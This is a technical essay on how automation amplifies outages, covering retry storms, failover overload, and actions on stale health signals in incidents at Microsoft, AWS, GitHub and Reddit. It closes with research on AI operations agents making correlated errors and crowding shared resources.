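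During a test at peak traffic, one of Twitter's main services entered a feedback loop involving garbage collection, the process that frees memory a program no longer needs. A longer queue filled more memory, so garbage collection took more processor time and slowed the service, which lengthened the queue again. Engineers shed load in several steps, until it was more than 20% lower than shortly before the peak. Huang and colleagues report that the queue was still over 50% longer than at that earlier point, and the success rate was still falling. Performance returned to an acceptable level only after a restart.

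Pausing retries leaves more capacity for new requests. GitHub's engineers reduced the gateways' retries and had the load balancers refuse requests for Copilot tokens. The company has since begun introducing consistent retry limits, and retry budgets that cap retries relative to normal traffic. In a later report, GitHub (2026) describes an outage on 6 August in which the machines that run customers' automated jobs received jobs that were no longer valid. They kept retrying these instead of taking valid ones, and the backlog grew until engineers changed the software.

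Operators have to restore traffic slowly, because everyone waiting may otherwise return at once and trigger the same loop again. GitHub readmitted Copilot token requests gradually, one site at a time. It had to do the same on 26 August, when a burst of events overloaded a database that was already close to its limit. The engineers first set the limits on incoming work slightly too high, so they didn't protect the database. They then had to increase traffic by hand, checking the readings at each step, because GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker to reduce the load when the database first showed signs of strain.

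## Automation that moves load onto the machines still working

Retries overload a system by creating extra work. Failover can overload one without creating any, because it puts the same work on fewer machines.

### How much loss a fleet can take

Let u be the average load on each server, as a share of its design load, and let f be the fraction of servers lost. The total amount of work stays the same, so

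load per survivor = u ÷ (1 − f)

If every server fails above some load c, its breaking point, a cascade starts when the load per survivor exceeds c. Solving for f gives

f > 1 − u ÷ c

If each server in a fleet of 100 can carry its full design load, c is 1, and a fleet running at 70% of design load can lose 30% of its servers before the rest are overloaded. If a defective software update makes every server freeze above 80% of its design load, c falls to 0.80 and the fleet can lose only 12.5%. Losing a thirteenth server would push the others just past 80%, and they would start to freeze.

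Routine monitoring does not show that the margin has shrunk. Every server still runs at 70%, replies promptly and passes its health checks. Engineers can find the new breaking point only by loading a server until it fails, and the result applies only to the hardware and traffic mix tested.

| Average load u | Loss tolerated without the defect (c = 1) | Loss tolerated with the defect (c = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
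| 0.50 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 0.80 | 20% | none |

The defect does more harm when the fleet is busy. At 70% load, about 7% more traffic halves the number of servers that the defective fleet can lose without collapsing. A fleet may therefore run for months with such a defect, occasionally losing a few servers without trouble, and then collapse when the same number fail at a busy hour.

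Servers in a real fleet fail at different loads, which can stop a cascade partway. Suppose only ten of the 100 servers have the defect, and a power fault takes out 20 servers, two of them defective. The load on the rest rises to 87.5%, so the other eight defective servers freeze. The remaining 72 then run at 97%, just within their capacity. With the defect in a tenth of its servers, the fleet can lose about 22% of them to a fault and keep running, compared with 30% if no server has the defect and 12.5% if every server does.

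Operators spread load across many servers because this handles small faults well. If five servers in the fleet of 100 fail, the other 95 run at about 74% of capacity, which is safe even with the defect. If those five belonged to a separate group of ten that carried its own load, the other five would run at 140% and fail. But once losses pass the limit, spreading the load across the fleet overloads every remaining server.

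### Microsoft 365, November 2026

In the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, a hidden Windows defect lowered the load at which the gateway servers for Exchange Online, the email service, failed, and automation kept redistributing the load. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used and was not present in standard Windows.

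*Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Information Age, 2026) draws on Microsoft's preliminary report to customers and traces the outage to a defect introduced in July by an update meant to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft rolled the update out over several weeks and ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under certain loads, though, the update caused lock contention, in which many processes wait for a resource that only one can use at a time. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said this stopped the machines from responding (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*).

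According to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, the problem was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, presumably because more processes could compete for the same lock at once. Microsoft had run its load tests on less powerful hardware and with a different mix of traffic, so the tests overestimated how much load the newer machines could handle. The gradual rollout didn't reveal the defect either, because a rollout tests an update only at the loads that occur during it.

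Microsoft wrote, "This change was not caused by AI tooling," presumably referring to the July update. The statement leaves open whether AI tools played any part in the outage or the response.

About 15 hours before the outage, a fault triggered an ordinary failover that moved Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, from one gateway system to an independent one that carried Exchange Online. The switch added load and changed the mix of traffic, so it may have lowered the servers' breaking point as well as bringing them closer to it. Information Age reports that isolated servers began to fail in some regions during this period.

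Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, and the final report to planned maintenance. The missing capacity raised the load on the other servers by about 16%, which did no harm by itself. The last condition was the daily peak in North American traffic.

Microsoft considers even the three conditions together to be within normal limits for servers without the defect. Some invented figures show how that can be true. Suppose the gateway runs at 55% of design load outside peak hours, Teams adds 10% to the traffic, and the peak adds another 20%. With 14% of capacity missing, the load per server is

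0.55 × 1.10 × 1.20 ÷ 0.86 = 0.84

A server that freezes above 80% of its design load cannot carry 84%, though a healthy one can. Any two of the conditions would have left the load at 77% or less, so an engineer who checked them individually or in pairs would have found nothing wrong.

At about 16:20 UTC on 12 November, engineers received an urgent alert about Exchange Online. Automatic redirection then spread the failure to more than 80% of the gateway servers in under two hours. According to Spiker, Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, had reports from 74 countries and territories within about an hour.

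Microsoft had divided the gateway into capacity units in different regions, with boundaries between them that should have contained such a failure. The preliminary report attributes the breakdown of these boundaries to "a separate issue." The final report describes automatic redistribution of load across the worldwide fleet, so a region past its own peak could still receive the load that had overwhelmed servers elsewhere.

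The engineers took about three hours to establish that users were not sending more traffic than usual. The load on each working server was high because so many others were out of service. A surge in traffic and a loss of servers look the same on a single surviving server, because it receives too many requests in both cases. Engineers can tell them apart by adding up the traffic across the fleet and counting the servers that still respond.

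### Why restarted servers failed again

By 22:00 UTC the engineers had restarted many servers, tried to bypass the faulty components and changed the settings on some machines, without success. In one of the status messages from that day collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), Microsoft describes isolating part of the infrastructure, restarting it and returning traffic to it as a test. Information Age reports that in the following hours servers went back into service and stopped responding again when traffic reached them.

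The formula shows why a restart was not enough. In the invented fleet, the total work equals the design load of 70 servers, but each server freezes at 80% of its design load, so at least 88 must be running. If engineers restart only 20 servers and let all the users back in, each receives 3.5 times its design load and freezes. The engineers have to bring back nearly the whole fleet together, admit users a few at a time, or remove the defect. Without the defect, servers no longer freeze at 80%, so 70 are enough.

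Microsoft says it took time to find a defect introduced months earlier and to send the fix to so many machines. Engineers also had to restart each affected server before installing the fix, then restart it again for the fix to take effect.

Microsoft counted 23 hours and 50 minutes of impact, according to Redmond (2026) in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*. Some customers recovered sooner, and Redmond's own email began arriving again after nearly 18 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* says the impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, but Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 the next morning, after further monitoring and work on the email backlog.

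Retries were useful here. Microsoft extended Exchange Online's delivery retry period to 48 hours and found no business email that was permanently lost. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days did expire.

### Which services got away

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive partly recovered before Exchange Online did because they moved their traffic off the failing gateway, while Exchange Online had to wait for the gateway itself to recover. Teams had helped cause the outage by switching gateways earlier, though switching again shortened the outage for Teams.

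All three were still affected to some degree. Search and features that show information about people could fail because they use data held in Exchange Online, and Teams users had trouble with calendars. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant, had more serious problems. Microsoft reports that most users could not open it and that most prompts failed or timed out. One version, Copilot Cowork, might still reply but could not reach email, files or calendars in Exchange Online. A second route let a service avoid the overloaded gateway, but it could not supply data that was available only through that gateway.

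### AWS storage, April 2011

Automation moved users' requests in the Microsoft outage, but in an AWS outage that began on 21 April 2011, the load came from automated repairs. The outage affected Elastic Block Store, which provides virtual disks, called volumes, to the machines that customers rent. The service keeps copies of each volume, called replicas, on different storage servers.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes how storage servers replace lost replicas. If a storage server loses contact with the server that holds its replica, it treats that server as failed and searches its cluster, a group of storage servers, for another with enough free space for a new copy. Finding space normally takes milliseconds. The customer's machine cannot read or write the volume until the system has chosen the main copy, so a long search leaves the volume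 stuck.

At 12:47 a.m. Pacific time, engineers began to upgrade the main storage network in one zone of AWS's eastern United States region. A zone is a physically separate part of a region. The engineers meant to move traffic from one router to another on the same network, but mistakenly sent it to a smaller backup network, which could not carry it. Many storage servers had no working network and lost contact with their replicas.

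After the engineers reversed the mistake and the connections came back, the storage servers all started looking for space for new replicas at about the same time. They quickly used up the cluster's free space, and the servers that had found none kept searching. AWS calls this a "re-mirroring storm". About 13% of the volumes in the zone were stuck.

Suppose a cluster has room for 500 extra replicas. If a storage server with 20 replicas fails, the other servers can replace them all and still have room for 480 more. If a network fault separates 3,000 volumes from their replicas, the first 500 find room and the other 2,500 keep searching. The old replicas still take up space, because under AWS's rule the servers keep every existing copy until another server has taken over the data.

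### How the control plane was drawn in

The storm soon affected customers outside the zone. The whole region shared one control plane for storage, which had a limited pool of threads to handle requests. Requests to create volumes in the damaged cluster could not succeed, but each held a thread until it reached a long time limit. Eventually the pool ran out of threads, and requests from healthy zones failed too. At 2:40 a.m. engineers blocked requests to create volumes in the affected zone, and within ten minutes other storage requests were working normally.

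The cluster itself was still getting worse. Servers that found no space kept searching and barely increased the wait between attempts. The large number of connections also exposed a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order. It could crash a storage server that was closing many replication requests at once. Such crashes were very rare in normal operation but became frequent, and each one left more volumes in need of new replicas.

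The crashes also gave the control plane more work, because it had to help settle which copy of each volume was the main one. By 5:30 a.m. storage requests were failing across the region again. At 8:20 engineers began to cut the damaged cluster off from the control plane, which restored most services in the other zones. At 11:30 they found a way to stop the useless searches without blocking other traffic between the servers. By then the storm had continued for hours after the network fault ended, as a metastable failure does. The crashes had left a further 5% of the zone's volumes stuck, but other volumes had found space in the meantime, so the total was again about 13%.

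Volumes already running in the healthy zones were hardly affected. But customers needed the control plane to replace a stuck volume with a new one in another zone, and the control plane was failing during the worst periods. For about 11 hours, customers also had trouble starting new machines in other zones if those machines used this storage. AWS admits that its alarms were not detailed enough to distinguish this fault from the errors in the damaged cluster, so engineers initially missed it.

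Databases were more likely to be stuck than single volumes, because each used several volumes and one stuck volume could stop it. At the peak, 45% of the databases that AWS ran for customers entirely within the affected zone were stuck. If 13% of volumes are stuck at random, a database that uses four volumes has a 43% chance of using at least one stuck volume. Some databases had a second copy in another zone, but 2.5% of these across the region failed to switch to it automatically, mainly because a bug left the first copy in a state where an automatic switch might have lost data.

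### Three days of repair

The cluster needed more space, but AWS kept to its rule against reusing failed servers until all their data had new replicas, because reusing them could have destroyed data that might still be recoverable. Staff therefore had to physically move spare servers from elsewhere in the region. The restrictions that had ended the storm then made it hard for the old servers to connect to the new ones, so engineers had to relax those restrictions carefully.

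Large amounts of new capacity began coming online at about 2 a.m. on 22 April. By 12:30 p.m. that day, engineers had restored all but 2.2% of the zone's volumes, though some customers could not use theirs until the control plane was reachable. A large backlog of updates had built up between the control plane and the cluster. The first limits on this traffic were too coarse to let the right requests through, so engineers developed finer ones and built a separate control plane for the zone. Customers could manage their volumes there again at 6:15 p.m. on 23 April, more than two and a half days after the mistake. AWS could not restore 0.07% of the zone's volumes in a consistent state.

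AWS announced changes to almost every step:

- It increased the spare storage capacity, and planned to hold enough for large recoveries.
- After a large interruption, servers would wait longer between attempts and try to reconnect to their old replicas before looking for new space.
- Engineers had a fix for the race condition and planned to install it within weeks.
- Better time limits would keep one slow zone from using up the control plane's threads, and the control plane would refuse some requests when overloaded.
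- More of the control plane's work would move into separate services for each cluster.

AWS also promised to check its procedure for network changes and automate more of it, since a person had made the original mistake.

### A repair rule for one failure at a time

Both repair rules were sound for a single failure. Moving one server's users to 99 others adds about 1% to the load on each, and replacing the replicas from one broken storage server takes a little free space. But each rule relied on spare capacity in the rest of the fleet. When many servers failed or lost contact together, every repair drew on the same spare capacity, and the repairs began to damage the service.

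More of the automation's work was necessary in the Microsoft outage than in the AWS one. Microsoft's gateway servers had stopped responding, so the system had to send their users elsewhere or turn them away. Many of the AWS repairs were avoidable, because the network was working again and the storage servers could have looked for their old replicas first. Waiting carries a risk, since a volume with only one copy loses its data if that copy fails. But if a storage server breaks down once in three years on average, the chance of it breaking down during a given ten-minute wait is about one in 158,000. That risk would have been small compared with a storm that stopped 13% of the volumes.

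Extra capacity would have helped AWS more directly than Microsoft. More free space can hold more replicas, although a large enough fault can still fill it. Microsoft appeared to have enough capacity for conditions on 12 November, but the defect had made part of it unusable. Engineers did not know the true breaking point, so they could not have calculated how much more capacity they needed.

The redirection rule could also have left some requests unserved. If 20 servers in the invented fleet fail, the other 80 can carry 64 of the 70 servers' worth of work without passing the load at which the defect freezes them. A load balancer that stopped there would reject about 9% of requests. One that places every request pushes each surviving server to 87.5% of its design load, and the whole fleet freezes.

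## Automation that acts on false or outdated signals

Microsoft's gateway servers really had stopped responding when automation moved their traffic elsewhere. But automation that follows a sound rule can also take healthy machines out of service if the signal it receives is wrong.

### How a sound rule gets a wrong reading

A stale signal was accurate when a program read it, but the system has changed since. Kubernetes controllers are prone to acting on stale signals because they usually read from a cache, a local copy of the cluster's state that can fall behind. Sun (2022) tested ten controllers by tampering with the state they read and found 46 bugs. Stale state accounted for 19 of them, more than any other category, and nine of the ten controllers had at least one such bug.

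A queue backlog can also make a signal stale. Williams's *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture* describes how the discussion site Reddit moved a busy news thread to its own queue in early 2016. New comments overtook older ones still waiting in the main queue, so replies arrived before the comments they answered. Reddit's repair code treated the missing comments as damage, and every page view requested another rebuild of the thread. The requests filled the queueing system's memory, and voting and posting froze across the site.

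A health check can also fail because of a fault in the checker or the network rather than the target, and the missing reply looks the same in each case. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons facebook went down so badly last week* describes a faulty maintenance command in 2021 that cut the network between Facebook's data centres. Facebook's DNS servers, which supply the site's numerical addresses to browsers, could no longer reach the data centres. They treated this as a sign that their own connections were unhealthy and withdrew the routes by which the rest of the internet reached them. This precaution is sensible when one server is badly connected, because others can answer instead, but this fault affected all of them, and Facebook was unreachable for several hours.

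GitHub's *A Note on Today's Outage* describes a 70-minute outage in which heavy load on a file server disrupted the monitor that tracked which of two file servers was active. The web servers began to time out, and the load balancer removed them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) discusses gray failure, a partial fault that only some observers detect. It argues that better detectors cannot solve the problem, because no mechanism can give all observers the same information within a fixed time.

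Two controllers can also work toward different desired states. For example, an autoscaler raises the number of copies of a program from 50 to 60, and a deployment tool whose settings file specifies 50 lowers it again. The number keeps changing even though both are working as configured. In Kubernetes, at least four kinds of controller can affect this number, according to *Kivi* (2023).

Copies of the same program can disagree as well. In 2011 Reddit's application kept a list of databases, with the main one first, and dropped any database if a query to it failed. When a query to the main database failed, the application treated the next one as the main one and wrote new data to what should have been a read-only copy. Engineers later rebuilt the copy, which erased the new data.

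Kubernetes tolerates brief disagreements by design. The method in *Cache-Consistent Dynamic Load Balancing for Kubernetes Controllers* (2026) stops controllers from reading a stale cache when work moves between them, but several controllers may still manage the same object for a few milliseconds. According to the paper, this is not a major problem because the cluster only has to reach the desired state eventually. That reasoning is safe as long as no controller does anything irreversible in the meantime. AWS relied on similar reasoning in the system that failed in October 2025.

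### AWS, October 2025: how an old plan erased an address

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the database service DynamoDB became unreachable in AWS's northern Virginia region. Gergely reports in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the messaging app Signal stopped working and thousands of websites and apps went down. DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

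Customers' programs find DynamoDB through DNS records that list the addresses of its load balancers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of program keep these records up to date. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists them and sets each one's share of the traffic. A DNS Enactor then applies the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do this work independently in three zones, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

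Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. It then updates DynamoDB's various addresses one at a time. Each address has a lock that only one Enactor can hold, and an Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the main address |
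|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirms that plan 110 is newer than 109 | idle | 109 |
| 2 | waits for locks | applies newer plans, up to 145 | 145 |
| 3 | gets the lock and applies plan 110 | begins to delete very old plans | 110 |
| 4 | continues with plan 110 | deletes plan 110 | none |

The check in step 1 was correct when it ran but out of date by step 3. The lock kept two Enactors from writing at once, but it did not stop an old plan from replacing a newer one. AWS's designers had expected this to happen occasionally and accepted it because another update would soon correct it. They had not expected a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while it was in use.

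Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, said in an AWS conference talk that one Enactor had fallen far behind because it failed to get a lock several times in a row (transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*). This was very unusual, and the waits between attempts delayed the Enactor further. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing plans, most of which added capacity or shifted traffic and weren't urgent. Howard said the bug would never have surfaced with fewer plans.

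The deletion left DynamoDB's main address with no entries. Programs that looked it up received a valid but empty reply instead of an error. The next plan should have repaired this within moments, but each update also had to set a rollback record, which lets operators return to the plan previously in use. That plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle its absence. Since Route 53 applies either all of an update or none of it, every later update failed. The two spare Enactors could not repair the address either, because they ran the same code and needed the same missing plan.

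In Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), Hochstein counts five mechanisms that contributed to the failure, all meant to improve reliability: the redundant Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. AWS afterwards built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets a computer check possible orders of events. The original design did not have this bug; later changes to the software introduced it. Younas (2025) and *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) present simplified formal models of the race, made outside AWS. Ordinary tests are much less likely to find such a bug. Howard said that a test could run a million times without producing the sequence of events that triggers it.

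Hundreds of alarms went off for the team responsible, and the engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that directly indicated the cause. By 12:38 a.m. they had traced the outage to the DNS records. Many of their repair tools relied on a working Enactor, so they first had to get some internal tools running again. They restored the records at 2:25, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their systems discarded the stored empty answer.

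### The backlog after DynamoDB returned

AWS's rented machines run on physical servers. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each server, which is a time-limited record that the program is managing that server. To keep the leases valid, the program checks every server every few minutes, and these checks need DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. Machines that customers were already running continued normally, but AWS does not start new machines on a server without a lease.

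When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., the manager began renewing leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, as in a metastable failure. Customers who tried to start machines received an "insufficient capacity" error because leases on the servers had not been renewed, although the servers existed and worked.

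AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied those machines' queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

### Health checks before the network was ready

AWS could start new machines again, but a program called Network Manager still had to send them their network settings, and it also had a backlog. By 6:21 a.m. the settings were arriving late, so AWS was starting machines that had no working network connection.

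The separate health-check system for AWS's Network Load Balancer brought new machines into service before their settings had arrived. Some checks failed even though the load balancer and the customers' servers behind it were healthy. It is unclear from the summary whether the new machines were running the checks or being checked, but either way the late settings caused the failures. Results alternated between failure and success, and the system removed working capacity from DNS after each failure and restored it after the next success.

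This switching added load to the health-check system until its checks were delayed. The delays triggered automatic failover between zones, which took more capacity out of service. By then, the failed checks partly reflected the health-check system's own overload. Applications left with too little capacity had connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all available healthy capacity back into service and ended the connection errors. They turned failover on again at 2:09 p.m., after machine launches had recovered.

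Some automated actions were harder to reverse. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks led automation to terminate machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. AWS was still having trouble starting machines, so parts of Lambda were short of capacity until 11:27. Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces a machine when its credentials expire. Some machines' credentials expired during the outage, and Redshift began replacing those machines but could not finish. It made the affected databases unavailable while they waited for replacements, and AWS did not finish restoring them until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB came back.

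False account data also locked legitimate users out of AWS's support site during the outage. The site's designers had planned for it to bypass the account-data service if the service didn't respond, but the service returned incorrect data instead.

AWS had switched off the DNS automation in every region by 5:38 a.m. The engineers did not yet fully understand the race condition, but they knew it could happen in any region. They could stop the automation because existing records keep working without it and DynamoDB adds capacity well before it is needed. Howard said the team had a tested fix by 22 October and had the automation running again worldwide by 28 October.

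AWS also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover between zones. It promised new tests of the lease-recovery process and better throttling of incoming network work when the queue is long.

### Reddit, August 2016

Reddit's outage on 11 August 2016 began after engineers had switched off their automation. The site ran on servers rented from AWS, and an autoscaler adjusted how many were running. A small program on each server registered it in ZooKeeper, a shared directory that ran on its own group of machines. The autoscaler treated any server missing from the directory as dead and replaced it.

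Reddit's engineers were moving the site to a newer AWS network, and ZooKeeper was the last part to move. They planned to start a new ZooKeeper cluster, stop the autoscaler, switch the servers' registrations to the new cluster, and then point the autoscaler there and restart it. According to the slides for *Reddit's Architecture* (Williams, 2017), nobody was supposed to notice the change.

About a third of the way through the registrations, roughly a third of Reddit's servers shut down. The cause was Puppet, a tool that compares machines with a written description of their intended setup and corrects any differences. On its half-hourly run, it restarted the stopped autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old directory, so it classified every server that had moved to the new one as dead and terminated it.

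Puppet ran every 30 minutes, so a ten-minute migration started at a random time would have had a one-in-three chance of overlapping with a run, and a migration longer than half an hour would certainly have overlapped with one. The autoscaler would remove every server the engineers had already moved, so the damage also grew as they progressed. If Puppet had run when they were two-thirds done, Reddit would have lost about two-thirds of its servers.

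The Register (2016) reported at the time that the tool had switched ZooKeeper back on. Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, says the tool switched the autoscaler back on. His account explains the damage better, because ZooKeeper is a directory and does not terminate servers.

Replacing the ordinary web servers only took time, but the same autoscaler also managed the cache servers, whose replacements started empty. Requests that the caches normally answered went to the databases and overloaded them, and engineers had to refill the caches gradually. Educative's *Outage Amplification* reports an outage of about 90 minutes, followed by another 90 minutes of degraded service.

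### What a responder needed to know

Any person or program about to act on these signals needed to know how old the reading was. The slow Enactor compared plan numbers too early. This check is reliable only if nothing can change between the comparison and the write. AWS's locks already worked this way. An Enactor began each update by deleting the lock record exactly as it expected to find it, and Route 53 rejected the whole update if the record had changed. A similar condition on the plan number could have kept plan 110 from replacing plan 145.

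An up-to-date reading can still come from the wrong source. Reddit's autoscaler accurately read the current contents of the old directory, and the servers were missing from it. The autoscaler also needed a signal that the directory was no longer complete.

The automation also needed information about what people and other systems were doing. Puppet had no record that the engineers had stopped the autoscaler on purpose. The engineers could have changed the description that Puppet enforced or, as Williams suggests, put an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script so that a restart did nothing. At AWS, the health-check system needed a signal that Network Manager was running late, because a machine waiting for its settings fails the check just as a broken one does but only needs time. The automation that terminated Lambda's machines needed information that replacements might not start.

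A responder also had to judge whether so many failures at once were plausible. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in a region, so a clean-up that leaves its main address pointing to none of them is almost certainly a mistake. AWS said that before restarting the automation, it would add protections against incorrect plans.

The odds that servers are really dead when they look dead depend on how often real failures and false readings of that size occur. Suppose a fleet of 900 servers has 300 real failures a year, one at a time, and 30 false alarms about single servers. If one server looks dead, the odds are ten to one that it is. Now suppose a third of the fleet really fails together once in ten years, while a monitoring fault or a botched migration makes a third of it look dead once a year. When 300 servers look dead at once, the odds are then ten to one that the reading is false.

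Checking a second signal can help reveal that the first is false or outdated. Reddit's autoscaler, for example, already received load figures from the load balancers, and these presumably showed that the missing servers were still handling requests.

Some widely used software checks whether health signals are plausible, but Reddit's outage would not have triggered these checks at their usual thresholds. According to Envoy's *Panic threshold*, the traffic-routing program ignores health results by default only when fewer than half the machines are available. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, the controller that moves programs off unreachable machines slows down or stops once 55% of a zone looks unhealthy. If a third of the machines look dead, both programs continue as normal, though Kubernetes would take 50 minutes to clear 300 machines at its usual pace.

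AWS's load balancers ignore failed health checks if every server fails them, but in October 2025 some checks were still succeeding, so the rule did not apply. Cui, in *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*, reports that Amazon uses this rule with some scepticism because engineers find it hard to test fully. Where no such safeguard exists, Amazon sets a threshold at which the automation stops and calls a person.

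If all the machines in one zone look unhealthy, Kubernetes moves their programs to other zones at the normal pace, since a whole zone can fail. But if all the machines in every zone look unhealthy, it treats its connection to them as broken and moves nothing.

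## Why AI agents may respond alike, and how far they do

AI operations agents can choose from more responses than the fixed-rule programs that failed at AWS and Reddit, but if they all make the same poor choice, they are no safer than those programs. Since 2025, researchers have measured how similarly language models respond in quizzes, games and trading exercises, but not in incident repair.

### What makes agents alike and what separates them

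Model monoculture means that many agents depend on the same or closely related AI models. Agents that run on the same base model share what it learned in training, including its mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat a shared model as a risk that adding more agents cannot diversify away, like a factor that affects all of a bank's loans. Their work is mathematical and uses illustrative parameters, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

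Shared instructions can also make agents respond alike. If a runbook (a written procedure for handling a type of incident) begins with a restart, agents built on different models may all try a restart first. Agents that read the same monitoring data are exposed to the same errors in it. If agents can see one another's choices, the first few diagnoses may sway the rest.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monoculture collapse, in which agents on similar models are vulnerable to the same input, from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors. An operator can reduce conformity bias by hiding the agents' choices from one another, but this does not remove a shared vulnerability.

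Random sampling can make otherwise identical agents respond differently to the same prompt, because a language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually draws one at random. This helps only when no action is nearly certain. If the probability of choosing a restart is 60%, about 60 of 100 copies restart, but at 99% nearly all of them do. A setting called temperature makes the draws more or less random. Mori and Johnson point out that temperature acts on the words an agent generates, and that reversing the final decision with a fixed probability varies agents' actions more reliably.

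Agents also respond differently when their context differs, since one that reads a web server's logs has different evidence from one that reads the database's. Permissions can stop agents that reach the same conclusion from all acting on it. If ten agents decide that a database needs a failover but only one has permission to order it, the database fails over once, though the other nine may still all take the same alternative action.

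### How often models make the same mistake

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the useful figure is how often they agree when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

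On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared base architecture each raised the agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying models from two companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

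Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a lenient baseline for judging whether two models fail alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which is how often the other models give the same wrong answer to that question. For an operator, though, it makes little difference why two agents choose the same wrong repair.

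More recent measurements also show high agreement between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters.

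These figures matter for a common safeguard, in which a second model must confirm a diagnosis before a repair runs. Suppose a fault has four possible causes and both models are wrong. If they picked among the three wrong causes at random, they would disagree two-thirds of the time, and the check would block those repairs. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the check blocks only 40% of the repairs, and at 87% it blocks 13%.

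### Sixteen agents and two servers

Crowding the same resource is a different problem from giving the same wrong answer, because each agent's choice may be reasonable by itself. The experiment closest to operations is in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Each of 16 agents had one job to finish before a deadline. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B could process two. If too many jobs arrived, a lottery decided which ones went through, and the rest had to try again.

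In a version with both servers working, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents chose server A, the ten that A rejected switched to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the groups finished sooner because A could process three times as many jobs as B.

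In the main version, A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed A as unavailable. The researchers set up a situation in which 12 agents had so far used only B. Without an explanation that A might recover, the agents chose A in none of 1,152 decisions. With a 69-word explanation and a more detailed status report, 58% of the Luna agents and 99% of those running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A.

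Luna's groups completed an average of 7.5 of the eight possible jobs in that round. Haiku's groups averaged 6.1, because their agents acted on correct information more consistently and so hardly ever used B.

The researchers also tested what happened when one agent had already succeeded at A and the others received a record of it. Nine jobs remained, and the number completed in the last round was

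jobs completed = min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)

With the explanation and the shared record, all nine Haiku agents chose A, so six jobs went through and B stood idle. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have had a two-in-three chance of success there and been certain to succeed at B. Sharing the record still cut Haiku's missed deadlines from 30% to 19%, but a better split would have saved two more jobs out of the original 16. All five models tested left capacity unused after sharing.

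They then gave every agent a number without saying how to use it. Agents on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and finished more jobs when the members of a group had different numbers than when they all had the same one. Each server's overall share of the choices barely changed, so in the variance formula, using different numbers lowered the correlation and kept the average almost the same.

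### One sentence that crowded a road

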